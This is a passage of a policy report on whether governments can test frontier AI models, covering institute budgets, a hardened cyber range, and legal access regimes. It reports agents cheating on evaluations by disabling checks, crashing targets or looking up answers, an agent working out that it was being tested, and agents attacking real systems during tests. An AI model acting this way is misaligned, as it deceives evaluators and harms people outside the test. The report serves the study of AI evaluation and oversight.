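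Copyright law is another source of doubt. It generally forbids bypassing digital locks on protected works. In October 2024, the Library of Congress declined to create a specific exemption for research into AI trustworthiness. The Copyright Office, which had advised against the exemption, thought most of the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms. An exemption would not have stopped a company from closing a researcher's account.

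Contestants on Gray Swan's platform are safer because the organisers have invited them to attack the models. Anthropic's channel for reporting jailbreaks that enable hacking also sets out when researchers may publish and lets them warn other companies. But it covers only hacking, so someone who finds a jailbreak that enables biological misuse of the same model must either apply to the bounty programme and sign its confidentiality agreement, or report the jailbreak without an agreed process.

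## Do governments have the staff, money and tests to keep up?

Unlike most independent researchers, government testers have the developer's permission to attack a system, but there are few of them. UK AISI, one of the largest public bodies of its kind, had roughly 100 staff in May 2026, according to The Star. They came from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies.

### Staff, money and pay

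UK AISI had more than 30 researchers on its technical team in May 2024, six months after its launch, and the government wants it to keep growing. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute's testing, research and technical standards work.

| Who | Staff, money or pay | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
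| UK AISI | More than 30 technical researchers | May 2024 | UK AISI |
| UK AISI | Roughly 100 employees of all kinds | May 2026 | The Star |
| UK AISI | £360 million of government backing (about $480 million) | May 2026 | The Star |
| UK AISI | A further £120 million | October 2026 | HM Treasury |
| UK AISI | Pay of up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), except for senior leaders | May 2026 | The Star |
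| CAISI | About $10 million for the year | 2026 | The Star |
| AI companies | Multimillion-dollar pay packages that many UK AISI staff gave up | May 2026 | The Star |

Britain's £360 million is apparently a total for several years, so it is not directly comparable to the American budget. But even spread over ten years, it would come to about $48 million a year, nearly five times CAISI's $10 million. CAISI's budget would pay about 51 people at UK AISI's top salary, with nothing left for computing. CAISI partly makes up for this by drawing on experts from other agencies through the TRAINS taskforce.

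Paying 100 people UK AISI's top salary would cost £14.5 million a year, so the new £120 million alone could cover it for about eight years. The institute also has to pay for computing, contractors and research grants, but the cap on individual salaries probably restricts its hiring more than its total budget does. Someone who turned down $2 million a year for a $195,000 salary would earn about 90% less.

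Some staff call the job a government "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave after a few years. The institute would lose people who know the developers' safeguards in detail, and the developers are probably the employers most eager to hire them.

Recruits can lose even more money from conflict-of-interest rules than from the lower pay. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the institute and now chairs it, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it was heading for a valuation of $900 billion.

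Developers also have far more computing power. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for one type of flaw, universal jailbreaks, in GPT-5.6. If a GPU-hour cost $2, that search would have cost $1.4 million, or about a seventh of CAISI's annual budget.

Governments may be tempted to accept computing power from AI companies. Britain is spending £100 million on a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will give it up to £200 million in credits for using their models. This arrangement may be a good one, because the laboratory's main job is not to test those models. But an evaluator that relied on such credits would depend on the companies it was testing.

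Most other countries seem to be further behind. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, used public information up to the end of August to assess how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of advanced AI. Most did relatively well on institutions and worse on technical evaluation and on checking whether companies comply. This is plausible because a government can announce an institute long before it has a team that can attack a leading model, which may take years to assemble. However, the assessment would miss any testing that a country does in secret.

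### A test that took five months to build

UK AISI measures AI models' hacking ability partly on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that people or AI agents can attack safely. It first used public "capture-the-flag" challenges, puzzles in which a hacker must find a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that these were too simple and unrealistic for testing advanced AI, and did a poor job of reproducing the monitoring that real attackers face.

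UK AISI's early ranges contained a weak path for the model to find. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one, a small and weakly defended company network. UK AISI then built a series of harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results from the hardest so far.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the simulation took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, a special workstation for administrators, and automated protection on its computers, and nobody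 deliberately left a way in.

The agents started with a connection to the network but no login details for its Windows systems. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that they were given the goal of obtaining the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research section, and no further guidance. They formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

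| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and in those four days the model beat a test that had taken five months to build. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

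A hundred runs at the median cost would come to about $17,000, which even a small institute could afford. Building the range takes skilled work and is much more expensive. Five people on UK AISI's top salary, working full time for five months, would earn about $400,000 in pay alone, or 24 times as much as the hundred runs would cost. More runs would also add little, because both models already succeed every time. UK AISI can still compare how quickly and cheaply models finish, but it needs a harder test to find out what they cannot do.

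A harder test can be out of date before it is ready. In one narrow set of tests, UK AISI has found that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete on their own doubles every few months, and that the doubling has become faster. If the length doubled every four months, it would grow by a factor of about 2.4 (2^(5/4)) in the five months needed to build a range. The designers would therefore have to aim well beyond current models, without being able to check that they had judged the difficulty correctly.

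One alternative is to use real products, which other people have already built and secured. The evaluation firm Irregular does this in its FrontierCyber test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top tier, "Elite", so the test can still be used to measure progress. But GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so human ratings may be a poor guide to how hard a challenge is for a model. An unsolved challenge based on a real product may also have no solution.

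### What the setup error changes

A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position on Zero Energy than UK AISI intended. They were supposed to have to take over the network's outward-facing computers before they could reach anything important. Instead, the router let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, and they used this to reach protected internal services directly.

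The results therefore show that both Astra models can take over a hardened network once they can communicate with its internal services, but not that they could have reached those services if the router had worked properly. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is less affected if Sol ran on the same faulty network, because it would have had the same advantage and still failed. Repeating the 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra with the router fixed would cost only about $2,000 in model usage, but OpenAI would again have to supply a version without its hacking safeguards.

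Those safeguards were off throughout, so the test measured capability and did not reveal a flaw in OpenAI's products. The range was easier than many real networks in some respects. No person or AI was watching for intruders, although a typical run lasted long enough for someone to notice them. UK AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly on simulated machines. Unlike most organisations' networks, the range was small and did not use cloud services.

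RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to such tests, which would make them more realistic. However, a human defender would have needed about 185 hours to cover 12 runs of typical length. An AI defender would be cheaper, but the result would then depend on its skill.

AI may also help evaluators find their own mistakes. The National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design of Zero Energy, but a sound design does not guarantee that every router is set up correctly. In a separate exercise, UK AISI used several models to look for weaknesses in its own research platform. One model found a five-step way for an ordinary user to reach other users' work and data. That search cost less than £150, and the whole project less than £1,000. The institute's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the problem.

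### Agents that cheat

A well-built test can still give a wrong result if the model cheats. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in late 2025, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how the test works in practice. They used an AI tool to search CAISI's old transcripts for cheating.

| Test | How agents cheated | Share of runs solved this way |
|---|---|---|
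| Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | At least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in order to pass | At least 0.2% |
| CAISI's own test of exploiting known software flaws | Crashed the target server instead of exploiting the flaw | At least 4.8% |

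Most of these rates are small, but 4.8% could seriously distort a result. If a model solved 20% of the tasks honestly and another 4.8% by cheating, its score would be overstated by almost a quarter. The rates are minimums, because the search may have missed some cases. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

Cheating can make a model look either more or less capable than it is. If an evaluator counts a run as a failure because the model cheated, the score may be too low, since the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. For a security evaluator, the cheating itself is also worth reporting, since it had real victims in the Hugging Face break-in.

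Hamin and Edelman suggest closing loopholes, stating in the instructions what agents may do, and using AI to help review transcripts. They also want evaluators to agree on standard rules for each test so they can compare results. Cutting off the internet would stop agents from looking up answers, but also from downloading tools the way a real attacker would. An institute could instead provide a fixed library of tools inside the test, though this would mean more work for its engineers.

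Agents can also benefit from what earlier ones leave behind. RAND saw a model save time and money by using the progress a different model had made on the same target. The second model's result is then a poor measure of what it could have done alone. Evaluators can prevent this by rebuilding the target before every run.

It is harder to prevent an agent from working out where it is. In April 2026 UK AISI described putting an agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. An agent that knows it is at UK AISI can reasonably guess that it is being tested, and may behave accordingly.

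### How much computing each attempt gets

Evaluators usually limit the computing an agent can use on each attempt, often by capping the number of tokens (fragments of text) it reads and writes. UK AISI has found that raising this cap changes how capable a model appears, how difficult a task it can solve and how fast AI seems to be improving.

A cap on tokens or time would have changed the results in Zero Energy. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens. A cap of 70 million would have turned at least six of its 12 successes into failures, and readers might have concluded that the network was fairly secure against the model. A limit of 40 hours per run would have stopped at least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successful runs. UK AISI points out that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guiding the agent could improve on its results.

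A failed test shows only that the model did not succeed with the amount of computing the evaluator allowed. This is a problem for governments because a hostile state might spend a hundred times as much on one valuable target. An evaluator could test at several budgets and publish the success rate at each. If the rate were still rising at the largest budget, the test would not have found the model's limit.

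Such tests are affordable at $168 a run, but the cost adds up quickly. Testing ten models ten times on each of 20 ranges would take 2,000 runs and cost $336,000. UK AISI could manage that sum, but it is more than 3% of CAISI's annual budget. UK AISI has published a free tool, optstop, that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough and uses the saved computing where more uncertainty remains.

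### How smaller institutes pool their work

Institutes with fewer staff can share the work of building and running tests. In 2025 a group of them carried out their third joint exercise, which tested AI agents. Participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the UK and the European Commission. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led those for hacking (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026).

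The fraud and leakage tests used nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The organisers put together 158 tasks, half about fraud and half about leaks. Most came from public tests, but Kenya wrote ten new ones about fraud, including phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran the tests on two models, and participants who knew each language checked the translations and marked the results.

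Some tasks openly asked for help with a crime, such as finding a fake passport. Others hid malicious instructions in a file that the agent had to read. A third group was innocent but easy to handle badly, like a request to post several tweets from a file when one tweet contained a password. Refusing an innocent task counted as a failure, so an agent could not get a perfect score by refusing everything.

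The institutes were more interested in learning how to test agents than in the scores. They found the tasks fairly easy to translate, but the agents' tools were harder. The tools are computer code, and the participants had to decide which parts a programmer working in Korean or Hindi would write in that language. They also found that a language model simulating a tool could give different answers each time, so they wrote the tools by hand to keep the comparison between languages fair.

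These tools were all simulated. An agent that tried to send money or post a message only received a reply describing what would have happened. This made the tests less realistic, but they couldn't harm anyone outside. With simulated tools, UK AISI's agents would not have reached GitHub in July 2026, although hacking is much harder to simulate than a bank transfer.

The organisers also tested whether AI could do the marking, by having two other models judge each transcript and counting how often they disagreed with the human markers. If every task ran in every language on both agents, there were 2,844 transcripts. At five minutes each, marking them by hand would take about 237 hours, so reliable AI judges would greatly help a small institute. But one of the two judges officially supported only English, and human markers can disagree about what a task's author intended.

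Exercises like this are a good way to build skills, and they cover languages that a British or American team might neglect. They are less suited to finding new flaws in the latest products. Most of the tasks were already public, so developers could have trained on them, and seventy named contributors had to coordinate their work on only two agents. An institute with ten testers might find more flaws by spending a month attacking one product popular in its own country.

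Sharing software may save more effort than sharing tests. UK AISI released its testing platform, Inspect, in April 2024 and has since published tools for isolating agents and reading transcripts. A new institute can use all of these immediately, but it still has to decide what to test and find people who can tell whether a strange result is a flaw in the model or a mistake in the test.

### Will governments always be behind?

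Many people who work on the subject think governments are falling behind. Olivia Shen, who helped arrange contacts between the British institute and Australia's government, told The New York Times that governments are "losing pace every day". Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, worries that institutions respond too slowly compared with how fast the technology changes. Zero Energy supports this view, as do the differences in pay and computing between governments and developers. Developers also know what their next model can do months before a government sees it.

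A team looking for flaws can succeed with fewer resources than the developer, because it needs to find only one serious weakness while the developer has to defend every part of the system. CAISI, which is small even by government standards, found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. UK AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model.

The number of new models also doesn't have to overwhelm government evaluators. If five developers each released a major version every ten weeks, there would be 26 a year. Testing each one with five people for two months would take about 22 full-time staff. That is less than a quarter of UK AISI's staff, so it could manage the work if it could hire enough people with the right skills. At UK AISI's top salary, the same team would cost CAISI about $4.3 million, more than two fifths of its budget.

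Flaws will take longer to find as safeguards improve. UK AISI's experts already need hours instead of minutes to find one in the best-defended systems. If finding a flaw in the next generation took 70 hours, one tester would need about two weeks, which is still practical. If it took 700 hours, the tester would need more than four months, and the institute would have to choose its targets much more carefully.

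A small team can improve its chances of finding flaws by avoiding the parts of a system that the developer has tested most. It could concentrate on a new product feature, a connection between the model and ordinary software, or a type of misuse where defences are known to be weaker. It could also look for techniques that work on several companies' models, so that one discovery leads to several repairs. But to choose well, the team needs to know what the developer has already tried.

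The case that governments can't keep up is stronger when they must judge whether a system is safe enough to release. That requires testing many kinds of misuse, with enough computing power to approach what a determined attacker could do and with tests that the newest models can't already beat. A team of 20 may find several serious flaws in a year and still be unable to say how many remain.

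## What can governments require developers to hand over?

A government can download open-weight models to test them, but for any other model it needs the developer's consent or a law that requires access. Britain and the United States have no national law that requires developers to make their models available for testing. The European Union has been able to enforce such a law since August 2026, and China requires a security assessment before a company launches a chatbot to the public.

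| Arrangement | What officials can see | When | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's agreements | Whatever the company supplies, which has included prototypes and helpful-only models | Often before release | No penalty |
| CAISI's agreements | Unreleased models, including versions with reduced safeguards | Before and after release | No penalty |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Models with advanced hacking abilities | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners | No penalty in the order |
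| White House Accord of September 2026 | Nothing directly, because companies hire their own auditors | Companies to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 | No penalty |
| EU AI Act | Documents, source code and the model itself | Mainly once the model is on the EU market | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| China's rules | The company's security assessment and the model's answers to test questions | Before public launch | No public launch |
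| California and New York laws | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Mostly after something has gone wrong | Fines |

### Access by agreement

Developers give UK AISI access voluntarily. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, several leading developers agreed in principle that governments should test new models before release, and Britain has since signed memoranda with individual companies. Its July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI, for example, has no legal force. OpenAI still worked with UK AISI that summer more closely than a law could easily require.

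CAISI signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that by May 2026 CAISI had renegotiated both to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and President Trump's AI Action Plan. That month it also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five companies about 20 months after the first two signed. The new agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research.

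### Who got Claude Mythos Preview?

Claude Mythos Preview showed how uneven voluntary access can be. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that the model was too good at hacking for general release, and gave it only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that the programme began with an inner circle of 12 American partners and 40 other organisations. Heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that American government agencies were among the early users.

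| Public body | Access to Mythos Preview in spring 2026 | Access to later versions |
|---|---|---|
| US government agencies | Yes | Comparable US organisations reportedly had Mythos 5.1 before release |
| UK AISI | Yes, and it published results in April | Reportedly not given Mythos 5.1 before release |
| BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency | Talks with Anthropic, but no testing | Not known |
| EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act | Talks with Anthropic, but no access by early May | Not known |
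| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | None confirmed | Mythos 5 from September, but not 5.1 |

Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed that it had even opened talks. Staff numbers do not explain why Britain did better, since the EU's AI Office had more than 125 people, about as many as UK AISI. The Decoder attributes Britain's success to its technical staff and its relationships with developers, and notes that the AI Office had struggled to hire.

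Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that Anthropic would have had binding obligations if it had put the model on the EU market. It had not, so the EU had little legal basis for demands. The Commission might still have had an argument, because EU guidelines treat some internal use as placing a model on the market, for instance when that use is essential to a service offered in the EU. But a developer can apparently postpone many of its duties by limiting its most dangerous model to selected partners, and that is also the period when a government would most like to see the model.

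In May, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier promised to obtain Mythos "if needed" once the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that OpenAI meanwhile offered the Commission access to its own hacking-capable model. Competition between developers can therefore give governments access to some models, but it does not help a government that needs to test a particular one.

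ENISA eventually gained access to Mythos 5 through negotiation. Anthropic proposed access in late May, and the two sides then spent months on the terms, including how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA may use the model only for defensive purposes. Such use can help find bugs in European software, but it is different from looking for flaws in Anthropic's safeguards.

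### The version Britain did not get

Britain's access later proved less secure than it had looked. *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, an article on the technology news site The Next Web, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI. The newspaper described this as the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist.

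Anthropic did not publicly explain why it reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. The reason may have been practical, since Anthropic had paused outside organisations' hacking tests of its unreleased models after the July incidents, and UK AISI had just had its own incident with Mythos 5. But that would not easily explain why American organisations reportedly received the model. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the Cabinet Office replied that UK AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

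Commentators disagreed about what to conclude from the refusal. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expected more refusals, because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner for artists' rights, argued that an institute that depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth". One refusal is weak evidence of a policy. But whatever the reason for this one, Britain had no legal way to reverse it, even though UK AISI had already shown what it could do with access.

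### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), which set up a procedure for early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. The order put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge and gave them 60 days to create classified tests of hacking ability and decide what result would make a model a "covered frontier model".

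A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that definition. The NSA's director decides after consulting other officials. Critics worry about giving this role to an agency that also exploits software flaws. The developer can then let the government use the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Officials and the developer choose those partners together, and they might include companies that run critical infrastructure.

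The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may be well before the public launch. If a developer planned to release a model to partners on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, officials could have it from about 1 September. Thirty days include about 21 working days, just over the 20 that Charnock and colleagues consider the minimum for even basic tests. But 30 days is the maximum, so a developer could offer three days of access and still follow the procedure.

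The order also focuses on capability and does not mention tests of safeguards, so a developer could cooperate fully without any official trying to jailbreak the product that customers will use. Anthropic has promised more. In June, it committed to giving the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with company engineers working alongside the testers. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly and to supply computing power for government tests.

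The order also created a clearinghouse where the government and companies coordinate to find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. The order describes the clearinghouse's work in terms of ordinary software, so it may not be the clearinghouse for jailbreaks that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want.

The administration finished the early-access framework by its deadline at the start of August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 9 September, a coalition asked the president to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026), but the administration had still not published it the next day, CBS News reported. There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but it is much harder to see why the public should not know how long officials get to test a model, whether they test safeguards, and what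 happens if they find a serious flaw.

### How voluntary is the American system?

The order expressly rules out mandatory licences and mandatory approval before release. But Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary only "in form", and events that June support the firm's caution.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of the jailbreak Amazon's researchers had found. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone. When the government lifted the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026)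 also reports that OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request.

A developer that has watched this happen to a competitor may not feel free to refuse the next request for early access. The US government therefore has considerable power over developers but no published standard for using it. Anthropic's tests after the shutdown suggest why a standard matters. The company found that every other model it tried, including several much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack as the jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the government took a leading product off the market over a jailbreak that gave attackers almost nothing new.

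### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Its commitments to safety practices are voluntary, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) and CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

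The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce how it will introduce technical controls. These include controls to stop models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review whether it is complying.

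These commitments respond fairly directly to the summer's incidents, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had reliable live monitoring of its hacking tests, but they give the government no access. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the companies set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, even if the first real examination were many months away.

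The Accord also covers a different group of companies from CAISI's agreements. Microsoft has agreed to let CAISI test its models but did not sign the Accord. Meta and Nvidia signed it but were not among the five companies CAISI named in May.

### What the EU can demand

In August 2025, the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, began imposing duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The European Commission has been able to investigate those companies, order changes and impose fines only since 2 August 2026, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. The EU has also postponed parts of the Act, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the proposed delays did not directly affect these powers.

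An investigation would normally begin with documents. Article 91 lets the Commission request the technical documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to judge whether a company is complying. This could in principle include telemetry figures, such as how many times a certain attack appeared in a month. A company that refuses risks a fine for the refusal alone, according to TNW's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

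*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office test a model to check compliance when the company's information is insufficient, or to investigate "systemic risks", which are large-scale harms from the most capable models. A warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation of systemic risks. The office must consult a board of member-state representatives before any evaluation. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards before requesting access to the model.

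Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which dates from July, that access can include the model's weights (its parameters), its source code and the computers that run it. Testers may also inspect and change the state of the system while they use it. The Commission can ask for as much access as the company's own employees have. On paper, this goes at least as far as AL3, the deepest level that Charnock and colleagues describe, and much further than any arrangement that Brundage and colleagues knew of in January 2026.

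The rules also address several practical complaints from outside evaluators. The Commission can specify how fast the model must respond and how many requests it must handle, so the developer cannot quietly slow the tests down. It can also require the developer to turn off logging of the testers' activity. This keeps test questions secret and prevents the developer from adjusting its model to them, but it also means the developer cannot start fixing a flaw until the Commission describes it.

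The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. The rules don't say that such a contract disqualifies an expert, so the Commission can decide case by case. Excluding everyone with a recent contract would rule out many of the best testers, who work for firms that developers hire, but being too lenient would let a company's former contractor judge its models.

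After an evaluation, the Commission can use Article 93 to make a company comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk. The Act's recitals, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, also mention restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before finishing its investigation if it has initial evidence that the company broke the law. Otherwise, the company gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it.

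Article 101 of the EU AI Act sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, so handing over the model would probably cost it less than refusing.

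### What the EU has used so far

By early December 2026, the European Commission did not appear to have announced a compulsory evaluation or a fine under its enforcement powers, though it may have requested information without saying so. The AI Office has said that it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which companies explain how they assess and reduce risks. The Commission had been holding these dialogues for a year before its enforcement powers began in August, and said they would continue as before.

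ENISA got access to Mythos 5 a month after the powers took effect. The threat of using them may have helped, but the evidence is thin, because Anthropic had offered access in May and the Commission credited "constructive collaboration". TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra by September. OpenAI had volunteered access to an earlier model.

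Staffing could limit the AI Office's powers more than the law does. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Without experts to examine a model's parameters, the office would learn little from receiving them. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, wants the office to be able to test models' hacking ability itself so that it no longer relies on developers' own reports.

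CEPS also points out that the US government was able to cut off European users of Fable 5 overnight. If similar American export controls barred foreign nationals from a model while the Commission demanded access to it, the developer might have to break one government's rules to obey the other's. European law allows fines, but the threat of a fine may not be enough to secure access if the American penalty is worse.

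### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, while Meta declined. Its safety chapter commits a company to having qualified independent evaluators test a model that poses systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. The company can skip the outside tests if the model is as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched for suitable evaluators and found none.

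This commitment to outside testing is stronger than most that Stelling and colleagues found in companies' own frameworks. However, the company still chooses the evaluator, while under Article 92 the Commission does. The Code does not define "appropriate" access, so the value of these tests also depends heavily on how much access the company allows.

### China's assessment before launch

China goes further than the EU in requiring an assessment before the public can use a product. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. A 2024 technical standard describes the assessment. Among other things, testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a prepared bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.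 The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials also questioned the models directly.

The system gives the Chinese government an early look at every major public chatbot, which no Western government can require. But many of the questions concern political content, and a model could pass with 100 bad answers out of 1,000. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's models showed that a model can be publicly available in China and still follow an attacker's hidden instructions. The measures also do not apply to systems that a company uses only internally.

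### State laws and incident reports

In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027.

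Reporting deadlines vary widely.

| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline after the company learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A person's death | 10 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

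The definition of an incident matters at least as much as the reporting deadline. California's definition covers, for instance, loss of control over a model that results in death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to report it. An ordinary jailbreak found by an outside researcher would probably not count. Under these laws, officials therefore learn about harm and near-disasters, but about few of the flaws that might lead to them.

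The events of July 2026 also show that a reporting deadline can achieve little by itself. Anthropic had identified its first three incidents by 24 July. If New York's law had been in force and had covered them, the company would have had until 27 July to report. By then, agents running the same model had already begun attacking real people during UK AISI's test. The report would also have gone to officials in New York, who would have had no obvious reason to warn a British institute. Anthropic did not discover its January incident until August, so no deadline could have helped with it before then.

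California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This is unusual because most rules apply only once a company offers a model to others. But neither California nor New York gives officials the right to test a model. Illinois comes closest to an outside check. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Annual audits suit things that change slowly, such as whether a company follows its procedures. But Anthropic released three versions of Fable in five months, so an annual auditor would examine most models long after release.

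The penalties are small by European standards. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in about 26 minutes. The fine might still matter because of the publicity, but it would not outweigh the cost of delaying a major release.

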